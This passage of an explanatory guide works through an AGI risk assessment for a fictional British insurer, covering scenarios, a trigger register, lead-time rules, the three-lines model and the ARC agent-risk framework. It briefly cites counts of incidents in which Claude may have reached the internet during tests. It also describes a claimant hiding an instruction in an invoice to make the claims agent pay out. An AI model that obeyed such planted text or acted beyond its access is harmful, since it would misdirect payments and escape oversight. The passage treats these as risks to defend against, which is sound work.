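Developer B's agents cause five times as many incidents, but the company reports half as many. A customer who chose a supplier by the number of published incidents would choose the more dangerous one and penalise the company that looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them.

An incident rate is useful only if it is calculated from relevant uses. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,600 times as high, although the two searches found nearly the same incidents. This is because the first search covered tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the second included many transcripts in which it probably could not. The first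 figure is therefore more relevant to an organisation about to give an agent internet access. But the first search covered only cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, so neither figure predicts how often an agent would misbehave in payroll.

The bureau can measure that rate itself, because it knows how many payments its agent has approved. If clerks have checked 3,000 of them and found no errors, the highest plausible error rate, by a standard rule of thumb, is 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At 2,000 payments a month, that could mean two wrong payments every month. After 30,000 checked payments without an error, the limit would fall to 0.01%, provided the supplier had not changed the model in the meantime.

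## A worked assessment for one organisation

Suppose an insurer with 3,000 staff sells home and motor policies in Britain, and its board asks for an AGI risk assessment in December 2026. The company is fictional and its numbers and ratings are illustrative, but figures from real organisations have a source. At the insurer, the person who notices a warning may never have met the person who controls the money, whereas in the payroll bureau they share a room. The insurer's assessment therefore has to connect them.

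### What the insurer can't do without

The risk team asks the heads of five critical functions where they depend on AI, how other people's AI could harm them, and what a failure would do to the public.

| Function (staff, illustrative) | Where it depends on AI | How others' AI could harm it | Effect of a failure on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (900) | An agent reads claims, writes to customers and pays up to £1,000 | Faked photographs and invoices | Families wait for repairs or get a wrongful refusal |
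| Customer contact (700) | A chatbot answers half of all questions | Cloned voices impersonate customers | People can't reach anyone after a flood |
| Underwriting, which decides whom to insure and at what price (350) | A model suggests prices | Rivals' AI picks out the safest customers | Some households can't afford cover |
| Software (400) | AI writes most new code | Attackers' AI finds flaws | An outage stops payments |
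| Security (50) | AI sorts alarms | Thieves copy encrypted files to read later | Medical records leak |

Security uses little AI but is badly exposed to AI that other people use. The last column covers losses to the public, and a wrongful refusal even appears as a saving in the insurer's accounts.

### Four scenarios

The team chooses two uncertainties that affect different decisions. The speed of progress affects when the insurer must act, and the reliability of the systems affects how many people it still needs. "Fast" means AI can handle a complex claim from start to finish by early 2028. "Reliable" means fewer than one serious error in 1,000 claims.

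| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Steady help: AI speeds up routine claims and staff numbers drift down | Stalled pilots: AI makes odd mistakes and people still do most of the work |
| Fast | Rapid replacement: AI handles whole claims and rivals cut their prices | Capable but erratic: AI handles whole claims, but a few go badly wrong without warning |

"Capable but erratic" is probably the hardest of the four, because criminals can tolerate errors that an insurer can't. A fraudster who submits 500 fake claims makes money if five are paid, but an insurer that badly mishandles five of 500 genuine claims faces a scandal.

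### Rating eight preparations

The insurer uses Mengesha and colleagues' two scales, effectiveness and harm, each scored from 1 to 3. It also follows their advice to separate arguing from scoring. Department heads explain in writing how each preparation would work in each scenario, and two members of the risk team turn the explanations into scores. If their scores differ, they disagree about the case, not about what a "2" means.

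To count as no-regret here, a preparation must score at least 2 for effectiveness in three of the four scenarios and 1 for harm in all four. Each cell gives the effectiveness score, then the harm score.

| Preparation (ratings illustrative) | Steady help | Stalled pilots | Rapid replacement | Capable but erratic | No-regret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old encryption | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | Yes |
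| Retrain claims staff | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | Yes |
| Secure a second AI supplier | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | Yes |
| Rehearse a day without AI | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | Yes |
| Limit what the claims agent can pay | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | No |
| Inspect original documents | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | No |
| Stop hiring in claims | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | No |
| Let the agent settle every claim | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | No |

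Only encryption passes by a comfortable margin. Retraining, the second supplier and the rehearsal would each have failed if the scorers had given them a 1 in "Steady help".

The insurer shouldn't reject every preparation that fails the test. It needs the payment limit today because nobody has shown that its present agent is reliable. If someone does show this, the insurer can lift the limit in an afternoon. Inspecting originals works in every scenario but makes honest families wait, so the insurer does it only for claims above £5,000. The last two preparations would be expensive to reverse and would do severe harm if the AI proved unreliable, so the insurer leaves them off the plan until there is much better evidence.

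### The monitoring register

The ratings help the insurer judge what is worth paying for, but not when to start. Because it can't do everything at once, it keeps a register of when each item should start, with one named owner per row.

| Indicator | Source | Trigger (illustrative) | Owner | Action | Lead time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in encryption the insurer uses | Official security warnings | First warning | Head of security | Replace old encryption | 30 months |
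| Closed claims that the newest AI handles acceptably | Quarterly trial on 1,000 files | 71% | Claims director | Retrain claims staff | 9 months |
| Critical functions with only one AI supplier | Contract list | One | Technology director | Secure a second supplier | 5 months |
| Wrong payments by the claims agent | Daily check of 100 payments | Two in a week | Claims director | Remove its power to pay | 1 hour |
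| Faked evidence | Monthly inspection of 50 claims | Two of the 50 | Head of fraud | Inspect originals above £1,000 | 3 months |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | Complaints records | 10% in a quarter | Customer director | A person reviews every refusal | 1 month |
| Experienced claims handlers | Personnel records | Fewer than 250 | Personnel director | Hire more trainees | 24 months |

Two triggers have already been met. The NSA issued its warning on 2 December, and the claims function has only one AI supplier. The row on wrong payments takes effect automatically because a false alarm there does little harm. The row on refusals protects customers from the insurer itself.

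### When to start

The rule for timing comes from flood planning. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes the method for the Thames Estuary. Planners forecast when the sea will reach a level at which London needs higher defences, then subtract the time needed to plan and build them to get a "decision point". If the forecast is uncertain, they use the early end of its range, which makes the decision point earlier.

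The insurer adds one more delay, because its managers only take such decisions at reviews. It should start an action now if

A ≤ L + R

where A is the number of months until the earliest plausible date on which it will need the result, L is the lead time and R is the number of months until the next review. If the insurer waits for that review, it will have A − R months left, and the work takes L.

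| Action (figures illustrative) | A | L | Next review in 3 months | Next review in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old encryption | 6 | 30 | 6 ≤ 33: start | 6 ≤ 42: start |
| Retrain claims staff | 15 | 9 | 15 > 12: wait | 15 ≤ 21: start |
| Secure a second AI supplier | 0 | 5 | 0 ≤ 8: start | 0 ≤ 17: start |

**Encryption.** The six months come from the rough estimate that others could match Anthropic's and OpenAI's discoveries by about June 2027, which is the early end of the range and not the most likely date. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still want businesses to move quickly. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and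 eight technology companies have also urged businesses to move quickly.

If June is right, the insurer will be two years late even if it starts today, so it begins with the medical records in injury claims, which must stay secret for decades. It also changes its buying rules at once. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto treats agility as the real measure of readiness, so the head of security could report each quarter how many systems can change their encryption through an ordinary update.

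**Retraining.** In the insurer's trial, the newest AI handles 65% of closed claims acceptably. The insurer wants its handlers retrained, to check AI decisions and settle disputes, by the time that figure reaches 95%. At the fastest plausible rise of 2 points a month, that is 15 months away:

A = (95 − 65) / 2 = 15 months

That puts the date in March 2028, so the insurer can wait for its next quarterly review. The same sum gives the trigger in the register:

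trigger = 95 − 2 × (9 + 3) = 71%

With 1,000 files in the trial, the score is accurate to about 3 points either way, but with 200 the margin would be nearly 7 points, which is more than the distance between the score and the trigger.

**Second supplier.** A supplier could disappear at any time, as the US suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models showed. For a hazard like this, A is zero and the rule's result is always "start", so the decision has to be based on cost. Suppose a second supplier costs £400,000 a year and would prevent £6 million of the loss if the first vanished for a month.

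break-even chance = £400,000 / £6,000,000 = 6.7% a year

The board thinks 10% is a more accurate estimate and signs the contract. It needs to choose the supplier carefully, because a second American company could fall under the same suspension. An open model on the insurer's own computers would avoid that risk, if it does well enough in the trial.

### Why once a year can be too slow

An insurer that reviews its register annually has two bad options on retraining. It can follow the rule and commit now to training 900 people based on a 65% score, or it can wait until December 2027, when it would have three months left for retraining that takes nine months.

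The forecast can also change between reviews. Suppose a new model comes out in early January 2027 and scores 80% in the trial. The remaining 15 points would take seven and a half months, which is less than the lead time. An insurer that reruns the trial at once would finish retraining about six weeks late. One that finds out at its March review would be three and a half months late, and one that finds out in December would be more than a year late.

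The Thames planners check their indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Those intervals suit the slow rise of the sea, but if AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. The insurer therefore reviews the whole register every quarter, and reviews individual rows straight after a new model or official warning relevant to them. It reviews the functions and scenarios only once a year because they change more slowly.

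The Thames plan also shows that estimated lead times can be wrong. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full review raised the planning time for defences downstream of the Thames Barrier from five years to between 10 and 15. The review also moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's long-term future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. Experienced engineers had made the original estimates for familiar kinds of structure, so an insurer that has never retrained 900 people for work with AI should trust its own estimate of nine months even less.

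### Who does what

Most large financial companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The managers who run the business own its risks, a specialist risk function helps and challenges them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, restated the model in July 2026 with the board as its main audience, as its *Statements of Position* explains.

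| Who | Job at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Board | Sets the harm it will tolerate, funds the actions, takes decisions that are hard to reverse |
| First line: the owners in the register | Run the trials and checks, act when a trigger goes off |
| Second line: the risk function | Chooses the trial files, checks the arithmetic, disputes weak lead times |
| Third line: internal audit | Tests whether people did what the register says, reports to the board |

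*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how companies that build AI could use the model. The first line would be the people who lead each product or research project, with one senior executive ultimately responsible, because sharing responsibility among several tends to dilute it. For the second line, Schuett would expand the role of existing risk teams, which at big technology companies dealt mostly with lawsuits and reputation and seldom with harm to society. The third line would be internal audit, which medium-sized AI laboratories usually lacked and would have to create.

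The insurer has the opposite problem. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 96% of financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had the three lines. But an insurer's auditors may not know enough about AI to tell a good trial from a bad one, and if they can't, they will approve both.

There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence he found covered only internal audit. It included a survey of 37 audit chiefs in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. He still thinks the model would uncover some gaps that companies would otherwise miss, but says his case rests largely on plausibility.

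The criticisms he collects are a useful list of problems to guard against. First-line managers are rewarded for profit, and the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. When several people are in charge, perhaps none of them takes responsibility. At the insurer, the claims director would have to find the retraining budget if the score reached 71%, so the risk function picks the 1,000 files rather than the director. Each row has a single owner, who can't pass it to a committee.

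Auditors can also end up checking their own work. The IIA (2026) reports that 34% of audit chiefs in its North American survey were also responsible for their company's risk programme in 2025. An audit chief may advise on the register, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that internal audit should not make decisions for management. If the insurer's audit chief also runs the risk function, someone else should audit the register.

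### From an agent's abilities to its controls

The register lists the claims agent as one item, but its owner needs to know which of the agent's powers are dangerous. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a method for this, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

1. List what the agent can do on its own, such as pay money or change files. Two agents with different software but the same powers raise much the same risks.
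2. For each power, look up the risks in a shared list. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool it uses may break. The list also covers the agent's parts, such as its memory, and its design, such as its access rights.
3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drop those below a threshold.
4. Apply the controls attached to the risks that remain, then judge whether what is left is tolerable.

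In one example, the assessment of an agent that researches topics on the web starts with 38 risks. Ten pass the threshold, and these lead to 17 controls.

GovTech's *For Governance Teams* suggests a strict threshold for finance: a risk counts if both scores are at least 3, or if its impact is at least 4. The claims agent can handle files, pay claims and write to customers. These are five of its risks:

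| Power | What could go wrong | Impact, likelihood (illustrative) | Control from the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle files | A claimant hides an instruction to the agent in an invoice | 4, 4 | Scan outside files before the agent opens them |
| Pay claims | The agent pays more than its limit | 4, 2 | The agent proposes payments and a separate program makes them |
| Write to customers | A letter promises cover that the policy excludes | 3, 3 | Fixed templates, and a person approves sensitive letters |
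| Handle files | The agent overwrites a claim record | 2, 3 | Below the threshold |
| Write to customers | A customer believes that a person wrote the letter | 2, 5 | Below the threshold |

The last row shows a weakness in the scoring. One such letter does little harm, but the agent may send 200,000 a year. The framework's control is to state at the top of each letter that AI wrote it. This costs almost nothing, so the insurer adopts it anyway.

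The first two rows are more dangerous together than apart, because a hidden instruction could tell the agent to make a payment. Khoo and colleagues list such combinations among the risks that may remain after all controls are applied. They also warn that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. The separate payment program is therefore the more important control, since it blocks any payment above £1,000 whatever the agent has read. Like the payroll bureau's bank, it should also cap each payee's daily total.

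No one has evaluated the framework empirically yet, and its scores share the faults of any risk matrix. Its main benefit is that someone who knows claims but not computing can follow the steps from a power to a control. Similarly, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), asks organisations to limit agents' powers and define the points at which a person must give approval.

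GovTech expects an organisation to take six to 12 months to adopt ARC fully, after trying it on two or three systems. The insurer's supplier may replace the model behind the claims agent more than once in that time. The claims director should put this one agent through the steps now, and again whenever its model changes or it gains a capability.

### Changing two assumptions

The timing decisions depend on guesses about how fast AI will improve and how long each action will take. The insurer tests the decisions by doubling the time until it needs each result, then doubling the lead times, then doing both. It keeps its reviews quarterly.

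| Action (figures illustrative) | Original | AI improves half as fast | Lead times double | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old encryption | Start (6 ≤ 33) | Start (12 ≤ 33) | Start (6 ≤ 63) | Start (12 ≤ 63) |
| Retrain claims staff | Wait (15 > 12) | Wait (30 > 12) | Start (15 ≤ 21) | Wait (30 > 21) |
| Secure a second AI supplier | Start (0 ≤ 8) | Start (0 ≤ 8) | Start (0 ≤ 13) | Start (0 ≤ 13) |

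Two of the three decisions stay the same under every change, but the supplier contract depends on the board's estimate of a 10% chance of losing the first supplier. If the chance were 5%, the contract would no longer pay for itself.

Only the answer on retraining is in doubt. It would change if retraining took longer than assumed, but not if AI progressed more slowly. If retraining takes 12 months or more, the insurer should already have begun. The managers can learn more about how long it takes by training 60 handlers in January and timing it than by arguing about AGI forecasts. The money won't be wasted if AI improves slowly, since retraining was useful in three of the four scenarios.

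### What a ten-person organisation could keep

A ten-person insurance broker can't staff three lines, and it doesn't have to. The IIA says that not every organisation needs internal audit. The broker can assign each risk to one person, have a colleague with a different job check the assessment, and ask its outside accountant to review it once a year.

The broker can skip the scenario ratings and keep the table of functions, which fits on a page. Three register rows are probably enough: the bank payments that AI can touch, the one supplier it couldn't work without, and the customer files that must stay secret. An hour each quarter is enough to review them. The lead-time rule applies unchanged, and most of the broker's lead times will be short because it mainly has to ask suppliers what they are doing or switch to new ones.

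GovTech offers a simpler version of one important control, logging everything that agents read and write. A small organisation can save the logs in daily files and have someone look through them each week, whereas a large one would send them to a central logging system.

### Will anyone use it?

One objection is that registers turn into paperwork, with people copying last quarter's entries, marking every row amber and carrying on as before. Companies also struggle to make their risk functions work together. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature joint system, while 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage.

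If three people each spend two hours reviewing each row of the register every quarter, the insurer's seven rows take 168 hours a year, about a month of one person's time. A register with 60 rows would take 1,440 hours, and few people would read it properly. The insurer can cap the register at ten rows. Once it is full, anyone who wants to add a row has to argue for removing another.

The insurer can also test whether the rows in its register work. Twice a year, internal audit picks a row without warning and runs a drill in which its trigger has gone off. If the claims director can't remove the agent's power to pay within an hour, the lead time in the register is wrong, and the insurer has learned this before a real incident. A row also fails the test if its owner has to call a meeting to find out what the action involves.

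The insurer will rarely be able to tell whether the register prevents harm, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves no record. But it can count the decisions the register changes, so each December the board asks which rows changed a budget, a contract or an agent's permissions that year. It should remove any row that changed nothing and failed its surprise test. The payment check can be worth keeping even if it changes nothing for years, because it guards against a rare event.
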